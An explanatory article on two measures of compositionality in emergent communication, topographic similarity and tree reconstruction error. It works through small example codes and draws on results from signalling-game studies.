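# Tree reconstruction error and topographic similarity as measures of compositionality

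## What does it mean for a code to be compositional?

A language is compositional if the meaning of a whole expression is determined by the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Anyone who knows the English words "blue" and "circle" can understand "blue circle" on first hearing it. Researchers ask whether the same holds for codes that nobody designed. Emergent communication is the study of codes that artificial agents develop while learning to solve a task together. The agents start with meaningless symbols and end with messages that work, but inspecting the messages rarely reveals how they work. Two widely used measures of compositionality are topographic similarity, which measures whether similar meanings get similar messages, and tree reconstruction error, which fits an explicitly compositional model to the system and measures the model's error. Both also apply to the vectors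 that a neural network computes for its inputs.

### The signalling game

The standard experiment is the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau et al., 2024), a survey of 181 publications, credits it with shaping the field. In a single round, as described in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024), one agent, the sender, sees an object and sends a message. The other agent, the receiver, gets the message along with a handful of candidate objects and picks one. If it picks the object that the sender saw, both agents get a reward. Sender and receiver are neural networks, and a training algorithm uses the reward to adjust them over many rounds. The messages start out meaningless and acquire meaning because it helps the pair earn rewards.

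The objects are usually combinations of attributes, most often colour and shape. In *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020), each object has a value for every attribute, and the message is a fixed-length string over an arbitrary vocabulary. The candidates appear in shuffled order so that the agents cannot exploit their positions.

In a second version of the game, there are no candidates, and the receiver rebuilds the object from the message alone. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, preferred this version because the codes that emerge in the picking version depend on how many wrong candidates there are and what they look like. Their sender receives each attribute as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the value, and it produces the message one symbol at a time. The receiver reads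 the whole message and gives, for every attribute, a probability for each possible value. The objects have two to four attributes with between 4 and 100 values each, so the largest two-attribute world contains 10,000 objects. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) uses the same game. It treats the sender as a function *f* from objects to messages and the receiver as a function *g* from messages to objects, so a round with object *s* succeeds when *g*(*f*(*s*)) = *s*.

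A code can meet that condition without having parts, as long as it gives different objects different messages and the receiver can learn it. Trained agents sometimes settle on codes with no visible parts. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) reports a question-and-answer variant with 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One agent saw the object, and the other had to find out two of its attributes by asking. With 64 symbols available for its answers, the agent that saw the object mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that named the whole object. A red, filled triangle had at least two such names, symbol 14 followed by 31 and symbol 40 followed by 1. The agents earned near-perfect rewards in training, but succeeded only 25.6% of the time on objects held back from training,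 because they had never agreed on names for those.

When Kottur and colleagues cut the answering agent's vocabulary to 12 symbols, one for each attribute value, the agent used two-symbol answers in which the second symbol had no meaning apart from the first. Symbols took on stable meanings only after the researchers cut the vocabulary to four and erased the agent's memory between rounds.

They worked this out by reading sample dialogues. That is feasible for 64 objects and a few training runs, but Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, complains that such readings are slow, often subjective, and impossible for others to reproduce. Reading dialogues also scales badly. Andreas trained 100 sender–receiver pairs for a single experiment, and Chaabouni and colleagues generally trained ten pairs for every combination of settings. Someone who wants to know whether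 a smaller vocabulary or a larger world makes codes more compositional has to compare hundreds of codes, which is very hard without a numerical measure.

### The definition and its formal version

The classical definition comes from the study of human language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), a complex expression's structure and the meanings of its constituents determine its meaning. In "book thieves steal", for example, one rule of grammar joins two nouns into "book thieves", and another joins that phrase to a verb. If English is compositional, the meaning of the result at each step depends only on the rule and the meanings of the parts it joins.

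The logician Richard Montague gave this idea a mathematical form around 1970. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) explains that each rule for building expressions is paired with a rule for building meanings. The map from expressions to meanings is then a homomorphism, a map that preserves structure. Combining two expressions and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map to each and then combining the meanings. The logarithm is a familiar example of a homomorphism. It turns multiplication into addition, because log(*xy*) = log *x* + log *y*.

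Andreas carries this over to trained systems. Let *x* be an input made of parts *a* and *b*, and let *f*(*x*) be the representation that the system produces for it, either a message or a vector of activations. The system is compositional if

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*a*) * *f*(*b*)

for every composite input, where * is some fixed way of combining two representations.

For a linguist, this map runs from expressions to meanings. Here, as in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi, 2020), it runs from the structure of the input to the message, so the object takes the place of the sentence and the message takes the place of the meaning. The equation therefore concerns only the sender, and whether the receiver takes the message apart again is a separate question. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) studies the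 receiver, so it writes the equation from signals to meanings, as a linguist would. A function may also send many inputs to one output. When the map runs from expressions to meanings, this allows two expressions to have the same meaning, which is harmless synonymy. Here it allows two objects to have the same message, which leaves the receiver guessing between them.

### Derivations, composition functions and holistic codes

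To apply the equation, the researcher has to assign each input a derivation, a tree that shows how the input is built from primitive parts. For a blue circle, the derivation is ⟨blue, circle⟩. Andreas also uses inputs that consist of two objects, which have nested derivations such as ⟨⟨red, circle⟩, ⟨blue, triangle⟩⟩. The system under study receives a feature vector or an image and is not given the derivation, which comes from the researcher's knowledge of how the inputs were made.

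Whether a code is compositional therefore always depends on the derivation. This also holds outside machine learning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Compositionality* points out that the principle does not specify what the parts are, so one analyst may treat "sleeps" as a unit while another splits it into "sleep" and a present tense. Pagin and Westerståhl, in *Compositionality I*, describe compositionality as a formal property of an assignment of meanings relative to a syntax, and they note that changing the syntactic analysis can restore it where it had failed. In an attribute game the choice of parts seems obvious, because the experimenter built the objects out of colours and shapes, but it is much less clear for photographs or sentences.

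We must also choose the composition function *, which combines the representations of two parts into the representation of the whole. For strings the obvious candidate is concatenation, so if "a" stands for blue and "c" for circle, then a * c = ac. For vectors it is often addition. Addition ignores order and grouping, so a green square with a blue triangle gets the same sum as a green triangle with a blue square. A code that distinguishes the two therefore cannot satisfy the equation with addition as its rule. The classical definition allows any composition function, and Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), among others, object to this in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*.

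The opposite of a compositional code is a holistic code, in which each message has meaning only as a whole. Korbak and colleagues take the term from research on animal communication and build such a code by drawing a different pair of letters at random for every object. In their example, a blue square is "ia", a blue circle "hj" and a green square "gc". Their compositional code has "hf", "hi" and "jf" for the same three objects, so "h" means blue and "f" means square. A learner must memorize 64 separate entries to use a holistic code for the 64 objects of Kottur and colleagues, but only 12 for a code with one symbol per attribute value.

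### Why a matter of degree

Andreas identifies two difficulties in applying the equation to a trained system. One is that the terms on the right-hand side are usually missing. A sender that only sees coloured shapes never produces a message for "blue" by itself, so *f*(blue) has to be inferred from the messages for blue circles, blue squares and other blue shapes.

The other is that the equation almost never holds exactly. In one of Andreas's trained codes, where each input is a pair of objects and each message has four letters, the sender wrote "jbjj" for a red square with a blue triangle and also for a red square with a blue star. It wrote "jbbb" for a red square with a blue circle or a blue square. In these messages, "jb" seems to name the red square, and the last two letters seem to narrow down the second object. But the sender wrote "jjjb" for a red circle with a blue square, which should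 end in "bb" under that reading. The code has some regularity, but no assignment of letters to parts reproduces every message.

A yes-or-no definition classes this code as not compositional, along with completely random codes. It would do the same to a code for 625 objects (25 colours and 25 shapes, the size that Korbak and colleagues use) that was perfectly regular except for one message. Human language would also fail. Elmoznino and colleagues observe that the meaning of a word often shifts with the words around it, yet most people consider human language largely compositional. Researchers want a measure of how nearly the equation holds. However, a single number can hide the kind of failure, since a code with a few outright exceptions may get the same score as one that is slightly irregular everywhere.

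### Three small codes

An example with four objects illustrates most of what the measures do. The objects are a blue circle, a blue square, a red circle and a red square. Each has the derivation ⟨colour, shape⟩, and every message has two symbols.

| Object | Compositional code | Parity code | Constant code |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue circle | ac | ac | ac |
| blue square | ad | bd | ac |
| red circle | bc | bc | ac |
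| red square | bd | ad | ac |

In the compositional code, the first symbol gives the colour ("a" for blue, "b" for red) and the second gives the shape ("c" for circle, "d" for square). Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, call this naïve compositionality, meaning that each symbol refers to one attribute value regardless of its neighbours. Freeborn, who works with a nearly identical world of red and blue dresses and suits, stresses the benefit that half a message in such a code is still informative. For example, a receiver that gets only the "a" can tell that the object is blue.

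The parity code uses the same four messages but swaps two of them. Its second symbol still gives the shape, while its first depends on both colour and shape. "a" covers the blue circle and the red square, and "b" covers the other two objects. The code is named after the parity of a sum. If blue and circle count as 0 and red and square count as 1, the first symbol is "a" when the object's two numbers have an even sum and "b" when the sum is odd. A receiver that gets only the "a" learns nothing about the colour on its own or the shape on its own. With both symbols, it can recover the object without error by reading the shape first and then using it to interpret the first symbol.

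Kharitonov and Baroni test a larger variant of this code, with 31 values per attribute. One symbol gives the difference of the two values and the other gives their sum, both modulo 31, so decoding either attribute takes both symbols. This does not work with only two values, because sums and differences are the same modulo 2 and the second symbol would repeat the first. The parity code's second symbol therefore gives one attribute directly.

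Codes of the parity type are also common. There are 24 ways to assign the messages ac, ad, bc and bd to four objects. In 8 of them, each symbol gives one attribute, and in the other 16, one symbol gives an attribute while the other depends on both. None is fully holistic, because the world is too small, and a random assignment gives a code of the parity type two times out of three.

In the constant code, every object gets the message "ac", so the receiver can only guess. With four equally likely objects, it reconstructs the right one a quarter of the time. Andreas found training runs in which the sender had settled on one message and sent it for every object.

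## How does topographic similarity work?

Topographic similarity is the correlation, across pairs of objects, between the distance between their meanings and the distance between their messages. A blue circle and a blue square share part of their meaning, so in a compositional code their messages should share something too. Much of the measure's appeal is that researchers can compute it without knowing what each symbol means. Boldt and Mortensen call it the most popular metric for compositionality in emergent communication.

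### Origins in the study of language evolution

The paper usually cited for the measure is Brighton and Kirby's *Understanding Linguistic Evolution by Visualizing the Emergence of Topographic Mappings* (2006), which simulates a language passing from one learner to the next. Each meaning is a point in a square, and each signal is a point in a second square of the same size. A learner stores a limited number of meaning–signal pairs that the previous learner produced. When it needs a signal for a new meaning, it finds the three nearest stored meanings and works out where the new meaning lies relative to them. It then chooses the point in the same position relative to their three signals. The learner produces signals for a batch of random meanings in this way, and the next learner starts from those pairs. No learner sees the whole language, a restriction that Brighton and Kirby call the transmission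 bottleneck.

The first learner received a language that paired meanings with signals at random. For each generation, Brighton and Kirby plotted a grid of 81 meanings according to the signals assigned to them. The grid was tangled at first. Then regions formed in which neighbouring meanings had neighbouring signals, some regions displaced others, and after about 90 generations the grid had largely unfolded. This happened partly because the learners extrapolated from nearest neighbours, which favours mappings that keep neighbours together, a bias Brighton and Kirby acknowledge.

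They call such a mapping topographic and connect it with compositionality through examples like "large olive pike" and "large olive tench", which are close in meaning and share most of their words. Later papers credit them with the correlation coefficient, but their paper doesn't contain one. They preferred pictures because a single global measure lumps several processes together.

### The calculation

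The researcher first chooses a distance *d*ₓ between objects and a distance *d*ₘ between messages. A set of *n* objects has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. For each pair of objects *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ, with messages *m*ᵢ and *m*ⱼ, the researcher computes both distances. Topographic similarity is the correlation between the two resulting lists:

ρ = corr( *d*ₓ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), *d*ₘ(*m*ᵢ, *m*ⱼ) ), over all pairs *i* < *j*

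For objects with attributes, the simplest distance measure is Hamming distance, the number of attributes on which two objects differ. It also works for messages of equal length, where it counts the positions with different symbols. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is more common for messages. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one message into the other.

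Most papers use Spearman correlation, which replaces the distances with their ranks. A code then scores well if pairs that are further apart in meaning also tend to be further apart in their messages. Pearson correlation uses the distances themselves, so a perfect score requires message distance to increase linearly with meaning distance.

The four objects from the previous section form six pairs. For each pair, the table gives the Hamming distance between the meanings, then the edit distance between the messages in each code.

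| Pair | Meaning | Compositional code | Parity code | Constant code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| blue circle, red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| blue circle, red square | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| blue square, red circle | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| blue square, red square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Topographic similarity** | | **1** | **−0.5** | **undefined** |

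In the compositional code, the message distances match the meaning distances exactly, so the score is 1. In the parity code, the messages that differ most belong to objects that differ only in shape. The meaning distances and the message distances both average 4/3. The products of their deviations from that average sum to −2/3, and the squared deviations in each list sum to 4/3, so the score is −2/3 divided by 4/3, or −0.5. Spearman and Pearson correlations give the same score because each list contains only two different values.

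A constant code, which sends the same message for every input, has no topographic similarity score. Its message distances do not vary, so the formula divides zero by zero. Andreas found training runs that ended with such a code, so a researcher who averages scores over many runs has to decide how to handle those runs.

A fourth code shows that the score depends little on whether communication succeeds. In this code, the sender names only the colour, with "a" for blue and "b" for red. The receiver has to guess the shape, but the code still scores 0.5. The parity code scores −0.5, although it lets the receiver identify every object.

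### When a perfect score is an accident

There are 24 ways to assign the four messages to the four objects. The 8 in which each symbol gives one attribute score 1, and the 16 of the parity type score −0.5. The score depends on which objects get messages at distance 2 from each other. These messages divide the objects into two pairs, which is possible in three ways, and only the division that pairs objects differing in both attributes gives a perfect score. A sender that assigned the messages at random would therefore look perfectly compositional one time in three.

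A permutation test measures this risk. The researcher shuffles the messages among the objects many times, recomputes the score each time, and counts how often a shuffled code scores at least as high as the real one. The textbook significance test for a correlation would be misleading because it assumes independent data points, and the pairs overlap: in the four-object world, each object occurs in three of the six pairs. The compositional code has a *p*-value of 1/3, so no experiment in this world could produce a significant result.

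The problem disappears quickly as the world grows. With three colours and three shapes, there are 362,880 ways to assign nine two-symbol messages, and only 72 of them (one in 5,040) score 1. In large worlds, the risk is instead that a negligible correlation passes the test.

### Trained and untrained agents

The measure entered deep learning with *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, by Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018). Their objects were everyday concepts such as cats and sofas. Each was described by 573 yes-or-no attributes, like having a tail or being black, and had 11 of them on average. The receiver had to pick the right concept out of five. They compared meanings using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. They then correlated this with the edit distance between messages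 and reversed the sign, because similarity falls as distance rises.

The agents trained on 363 concepts, which form 65,703 pairs. With at most two symbols per message, they used only 31 different messages, so each message covered about 11 concepts. They still picked the right concept 92% of the time, and the topographic similarity was 0.13. With up to five symbols, the similarity was 0.16. With up to ten, it was 0.26 and the success rate was 98.5%. All three similarity scores were significant in a permutation test (*p* < 0.01).

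Some of the structure behind these numbers was visible in the messages. In the ten-symbol version, 32% of the mammals had messages that began with the same two symbols, and 36% of the vehicles had messages that began with a different pair. This is weak evidence that the messages were composed from attributes, because mammals share many attributes, and a code that marked the category and then continued arbitrarily would also get a positive score.

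Lazaridou and colleagues then looked at the messages of an untrained sender with random weights. Communication was at chance level, yet similar objects still got somewhat similar messages. They suggest that neural networks tend to produce similar outputs for similar inputs, whatever the task. A positive score can therefore come from the network's architecture and the way the researcher encodes the objects alone. A permutation test does not rule this out, because shuffling the messages also destroys the structure that an untrained network provides, so a comparison with untrained agents is also needed.

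In a second set of experiments, the agents saw images of simple 3D shapes. Lazaridou and colleagues computed meaning distances from the floor colour and the object's colour, shape and location. When the receiver had to choose among 20 images, the agents used 1,068 messages and their topographic similarity was 0.13. When it chose between two, the success rate hardly changed, but the agents used only 13 messages and the score fell to 0.006. Even this score passed the permutation test, so significance alone is weak evidence of how structured a code is.

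In another version with two candidates, the agents had only five messages, which sorted the objects perfectly by colour. This code is trivial to interpret, but it scored 0.06 because three of the four properties in the meaning distance did not affect the messages. A low score can therefore mean either that a code is chaotic or that the agents talk about fewer properties than the researcher measured.

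### The same method in neuroscience

Korbak and colleagues point out that neuroscientists use nearly the same procedure under the name representational similarity analysis. To compare the activity of a brain region and an artificial neural network directly, a researcher would need a mapping from places in the brain to units in the network, which is hard to establish. *Representational geometry* describes an alternative. The researcher presents the same stimuli to both systems and records, for each system separately, how much its responses to any two stimuli differ. This gives two tables of the same size, which the researcher can correlate. Spearman correlation is a common choice here too, according to *The topology of representational geometry*.

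Topographic similarity applies this to meanings and messages, and for the same reason it needs no dictionary linking symbols to attributes. In emergent communication, "representational similarity analysis" usually refers to comparisons between vectors. According to Peters and colleagues, researchers use it to compare the input with the sender's and receiver's internal vectors, and it does not apply directly to discrete messages. Lazaridou and colleagues made such a comparison for their image games. In the layers closest to the message, the correlation between the two agents was 0.62 to 0.85 when communication succeeded and 0.15 when it failed. Two agents can therefore have well-aligned internal vectors while their messages have a topographic similarity near zero.

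### How the distances drive the result

Boldt and Mortensen describe topographic similarity as "more of a family of metrics", because papers differ in how they compute distances and correlations. *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* combines cosine similarity with edit distance. *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication* (2023) uses Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points, instead of cosine similarity. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) adds up the differences along each property and uses Hamming distance for the messages.

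Some of these choices do not affect the score. If each attribute is encoded as a list of zeros with a single 1, as in the game of Chaabouni and colleagues, the cosine similarity of two objects is the share of attributes on which they agree. Their Euclidean distance is the square root of twice the number of attributes on which they differ. Once the sign of cosine similarity is reversed, both measures rank the pairs in the same order as Hamming distance, so Spearman correlation gives the same score for all three.

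The way distance between images is measured changes what the score means. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) mentions two options for games with images: comparing the vectors that the agents' own image encoder produces, or counting the attributes on which two images differ. A high score means that messages follow the agents' internal features if the vectors are compared, or the attributes the experimenter had in mind if differences are counted. Agents that ignore shape and describe the background could score well with the vectors and badly with the attribute count.

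*Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication* (Guo, 2019) shows how large the effect can be. In its experiments, the sender sees a collection such as four As and two Bs and must communicate how many of each there are. Guo built a perfectly compositional language in which every number and every kind of object has its own symbol. For example, "wsyr" means four As and two Bs, with "w" for four, "s" for A, "y" for two and "r" for B. Guo compared this language with a random code and with codes that emerged in two games, one where the receiver reconstructed the collection and one where it selected the collection from several candidates. The table has two distances for meanings and two for messages. BLEU, a machine translation score, depends on how many symbols and short sequences two messages share.

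| Code | Hamming, edit | Hamming, BLEU | Euclidean, edit | Euclidean, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly compositional | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Emergent (reconstruction) | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Emergent (selection) | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Random | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With Euclidean distance, the perfectly compositional language drops to 0.38, below both emergent codes. Guo explains the drop with an example that starts from one A and one B. Changing this to four As and one B moves the meaning three times as far as changing it to two As and one B. In the compositional language, each change replaces exactly one symbol, so the message distance is the same.

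In one emergent code from the reconstruction game, the messages for five Bs and zero to five As are "tthh", "thhh", "thww", "hhwh", "hwww" and "wwww". No symbol stands for "five Bs", but the message changes gradually as the number of As increases, which raises topographic similarity when the distance between inputs is Euclidean.

Both distances are valid, but Hamming distance treats numbers as names, while Euclidean distance treats them as quantities. English numerals are like names, since "two" looks no more like "three" than like "nine". *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) argues that languages with high topographic similarity are very likely to be compositional, even if synonyms and free word order can lower a compositional language's score. Guo's results show that whether this holds depends on the distance. Guo also reports that training successive generations of agents raised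 the score by about 0.1 with Euclidean and edit distance. Since a perfectly compositional language scores only 0.38 with those distances, the gain is poor evidence that the code became more compositional, and its numerals still did not work like human ones.

### Perfect codes that score below 1

*The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019) uses Hamming distance for meanings and edit distance for messages, so holistic codes score around 0 and perfectly compositional ones score close to 1. This pattern does not hold when an attribute value is expressed with more than one symbol.

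Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026) ran into the problem in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, in which two large language models from different companies played a signalling game with their weights fixed. A third model repeatedly rewrote each player's instructions using that player's own record of the game. The objects were strings of four letters with eight possible values each, and each message had 12 binary symbols. The optimized instructions ended up containing a code in plain text, with a block of three symbols for each letter. Using only these instructions, the receiver picked the right object out of eight in 90.6% of trials with objects held back from the game. A receiver that only matched patterns of repeated letters would have been right in 58.9%.

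Anand and colleagues give the example of an object "zjvx" with the message "ggm mgm gmm mmm". Changing the object's last letter to "q" changes the last block to "mmg", which is one edit. Changing it to "b" changes the block to "ggg", which is three. The meaning distance is 1 in both cases, so the correlation cannot be perfect even though the code has no exceptions. If the message distance were Hamming distance, this effect alone would limit the Pearson correlation to about 0.65. Edit distance adds a complication because insertions and deletions can shift one message relative to the other. For example, "gmgmgm" and "mgmgmg" differ in all six positions, but deleting the first "g" and adding one at the end turns the first into the second in two edits.

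On the objects that came up in the game, a perfect code of this kind scores 0.498. The code that emerged scored 0.472, which would look mediocre on a scale from 0 to 1. Anand and colleagues therefore divide that score by the perfect code's score and report 0.95.

In their second game, an object had three letters, each with six possible values, and a message had only eight binary symbols. Giving each letter its own block of symbols would take nine. One code that fits is to read the object as a base-six number and write it in binary. The models learned this rule in some runs, including one of ten with the original prompt-writing model and all four with a different one. The rule is completely systematic, but changing one letter can change symbols throughout the message, so even a flawless version has a topographic similarity of only 0.183. Anand and colleagues therefore never compare scores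 between the two games.

To divide by the ceiling, the researcher must know what the perfect code would be. This is easy in the first game, because the three-symbol blocks fill the messages exactly. If the messages have room to spare, perfectly regular codes can score differently depending on how similar their blocks are, so the fraction depends on which of these codes is the standard.

### What the score leaves open

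*On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication* calls the measure "grammar-agnostic" and uses it because nobody knows the grammar of an emergent code in advance. However, the score does not reveal the grammar either. In the four-object world, all eight perfect codes score 1, though some put colour first and others put shape first. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* similarly criticizes the usual metrics for not directly measuring whether a message strings separate pieces together or fuses several attributes into one piece. By contrast, tree reconstruction error, which Andreas connects to topographic similarity through an inequality, requires the researcher to specify how the parts combine.

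A high score does not guarantee that the message has parts that correspond to those of the meaning. Suppose we rotate Brighton and Kirby's square of meanings by 45 degrees and shrink it to fit into the square of signals. All distances shrink by the same factor, so the topographic similarity with Euclidean distance is exactly 1. But one signal coordinate now depends on the sum of the two meaning coordinates, and the other on their difference. Kharitonov and Baroni's code with 31 values per attribute applies the same construction to discrete symbols. Two objects that differ in one attribute always differ in both symbols, and the score with Hamming distance is about −0.07.

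## How does tree reconstruction error work?

To compute tree reconstruction error (TRE), the researcher specifies how the parts of an input should combine, then finds the compositional model of that kind that is closest to the system. TRE is the remaining distance between the two, like the scatter around a straight line fitted to data. A perfect fit scores 0, so low scores indicate compositionality.

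### The procedure

Andreas starts with a set of inputs and, for each input *x*, the representation *f*(*x*) that the system produces and a derivation *D*(*x*). The researcher then chooses a composition function * and a distance δ between representations. The distance must be 0 for identical representations and positive for all others.

The compositional model, written *f̂*, has one vector η for every primitive, such as blue or circle. To get the model's representation of a whole input, the researcher works up the tree:

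*f̂*(*d*) = η(*d*) if *d* is a primitive

*f̂*(⟨*d*, *d*′⟩) = *f̂*(*d*) * *f̂*(*d*′) otherwise

For a blue circle, the result is η(blue) * η(circle). For an input with two objects, the model first combines the colour and shape of each object and then combines the two results. The model is compositional because it has to use the same vector for "blue" in every input that contains something blue.

The researcher then looks for the vectors that minimize the total distance between the model and the system:

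minimize Σᵢ δ( *f*(*x*ᵢ), *f̂*(*D*(*x*ᵢ)) ) over all choices of η

With the best vectors in place, the error for a single input is the distance that remains, and the error for a set of *n* inputs is the average:

TRE(*x*) = δ( *f*(*x*), *f̂*(*D*(*x*)) )

TRE = (1/*n*) Σᵢ TRE(*x*ᵢ)

Because the primitive vectors are free parameters, the procedure works even if the system never represents a part by itself. The researcher looks for the vector for "blue" that best explains the messages for blue things. Peters and colleagues list pre-trained embeddings of the inputs, such as word vectors, as a requirement of the method, but Andreas's version does not need them.

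Language models produce a vector for every part of a phrase, so *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) takes the parts' vectors from the model under study and fits only the composition function. For the same family of composition functions, this can raise the error but not lower it, because the researcher can no longer adjust the parts' vectors to suit the whole.

If the distance and the composition function are differentiable, gradient descent can search for the vectors that minimize the total distance. It starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly changes them a little to reduce that distance. Korbak and colleagues start from random vectors and go through the data 1,000 times. For some choices of distance and composition function, the search can get stuck before it reaches the minimum, so a published score is an upper limit on the error of the best model.

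### When the error is zero

Andreas proves that TRE(*x*) is 0 for every input exactly when the system satisfies the equation from the formal definition, *f*(*x*) = *f*(*a*) * *f*(*b*).

If the equation holds, the researcher can give every primitive its true representation, so that η(blue) = *f*(blue). By the equation, combining the true representations of two parts gives the true representation of the whole. The model therefore produces the true representation at every step up the tree, and all the distances are 0. No other choice of vectors can do better, since distances are never negative.

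Now suppose every error is 0. Since only identical representations have distance 0, the model and the system give the same representation for every input. The model satisfies the equation by construction, so the system does too.

If the system never represents "blue" by itself, the fitted vector replaces *f*(blue). By the theorem, the error is then 0 exactly when some assignment of vectors to primitives reproduces every representation.

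The second half of the proof fails for cosine distance, which Andreas uses for vectors inside networks. This distance is 0 for any two vectors that point in the same direction, even if their lengths differ, so a score of 0 shows only that the model gets every direction right.

### Addition and the linear form

For those vectors, Andreas uses addition as the composition function, so the model represents a blue circle as η(blue) + η(circle). Addition ignores order. When McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) fit a compositional model to networks' vectors in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, they therefore combine each word's vector with a second vector for its role, such as subject or object.

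For messages that describe two objects, Andreas uses a linear form:

*x* * *y* = *A*·*x* + *B*·*y*

*A* and *B* are matrices, and the researcher fits them together with the primitive vectors. The same two matrices apply at every level of the tree. For a green square with a blue triangle, the model computes

*A*(*A*·green + *B*·square) + *B*(*A*·blue + *B*·triangle) = *AA*·green + *AB*·square + *BA*·blue + *BB*·triangle

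For a green triangle with a blue square, the triangle gets *AB* and the square gets *BB*. Unlike with plain addition, the two results can differ if *AB* and *BB* differ.

Andreas treats a message as a table with one row for each position. The matrices *A* and *B* mix the rows, so they can move a symbol to another position but cannot turn it into a different symbol. For example, *A* can keep the first object's symbols in the first half of the message while *B* moves the second object's symbols to the second half, which amounts to concatenation.

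Addition is enough when each primitive has a fixed place in the tree. In ⟨colour, shape⟩, blue is always on the left and circle is always on the right, so the vector for "blue" can encode where its symbol goes. This explains why Korbak and colleagues found that addition and the linear form performed similarly across a range of codes for colours and shapes. In one of these codes, "d" means blue in the first position and square in the second.

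Both functions are restrictive on purpose. If the researcher can choose any composition function, every code can score 0, provided no two inputs share a derivation.

### From symbols to numbers

Gradient descent requires numbers that can change gradually, but messages consist of discrete symbols. Andreas writes each symbol as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for that symbol and a 0 for every other symbol in the vocabulary. Messages in Andreas's game have four positions and a vocabulary of 16 symbols, so each message becomes 64 numbers. The primitive vectors can contain any numbers, so a primitive may contribute half an "a" and half a "b" to the same position.

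The distance is the L1 distance, which sums the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. One wrong symbol adds 2 to the distance, because the model's prediction has a 1 where there should be a 0 and a 0 where there should be a 1.

In the four-object world, the first symbol is always "a" or "b" and the second is always "c" or "d", so four numbers are enough to represent each message, one each for "a", "b", "c" and "d" in that order. The message "ac" becomes (1, 0, 1, 0), and "bd" becomes (0, 1, 0, 1).

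For the compositional code, the following vectors work with addition:

- η(blue) = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- η(red) = (0, 1, 0, 0)
- η(circle) = (0, 0, 1, 0)
- η(square) = (0, 0, 0, 1)

Blue plus circle gives (1, 0, 1, 0), which is "ac", and the other three sums are also right, so the tree reconstruction error is 0.

In the parity code, the second symbol still gives the shape, so the model can predict it perfectly, but it can't do the same for the first symbol. In any model that uses addition, the predictions for the blue circle and the red square have the same sum as the predictions for the blue square and the red circle, because both pairs contain each of the four primitives once. The actual messages for the blue circle and the red square contain two "a"s in total, while the other two messages contain none, so the model's errors on "a" must add up to at least 2. The same holds for "b", so the total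 error is at least 4 for four messages, or 1.0 per message.

Several models reach this minimum, and they distribute the error differently:

| Object | Message | Half "a", half "b" | Blue is "a", red is "b" | One exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue circle | ac | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| blue square | bd | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| red circle | bc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| red square | ad | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Average** | | **1.0** | **1.0** | **1.0** |

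The first model always predicts half an "a" and half a "b". The second uses "a" for blue and "b" for red, which is right for circles and wrong for squares. In the third, "square" adds a "d" and a "b" and removes an "a". This correctly turns "a" into "b" for the blue square but gives the wrong result for the red square.

The average error is therefore well defined here, but the errors for individual objects are not. Depending on its starting values, gradient descent may spread the error evenly across objects or concentrate it on one object. With squared distances, only the even split would be optimal. A researcher who uses the errors for individual objects, for instance to find idioms, should check that they stay the same across different starting values.

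With one-hot symbols, addition and L1 distance, a code for these objects has an error of 0 exactly when each position in the message depends on colour alone, on shape alone, or on nothing. This is because each number in a message is 0 or 1, but a sum of a colour term and a shape term takes at least three values if it depends on both. Of the 24 ways to assign the four messages, the 8 with a topographic similarity of 1 have an error of 0, and the other 16 have an error of 1.0.

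### The constant code

The model allows a message position to have the same symbol for every object, which leads to a well-known problem. In the constant code, every object gets the message "ac". If blue and red both have the vector (1, 0, 0, 0), and circle and square both have the vector (0, 0, 1, 0), the model reproduces every message. The tree reconstruction error is therefore 0, the same as for the compositional code, although the receiver learns nothing about the object from the message.

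The score is correct under the definition, which allows different objects to share a message. The code that names only the colour also scores 0, because the shape vectors can be zero.

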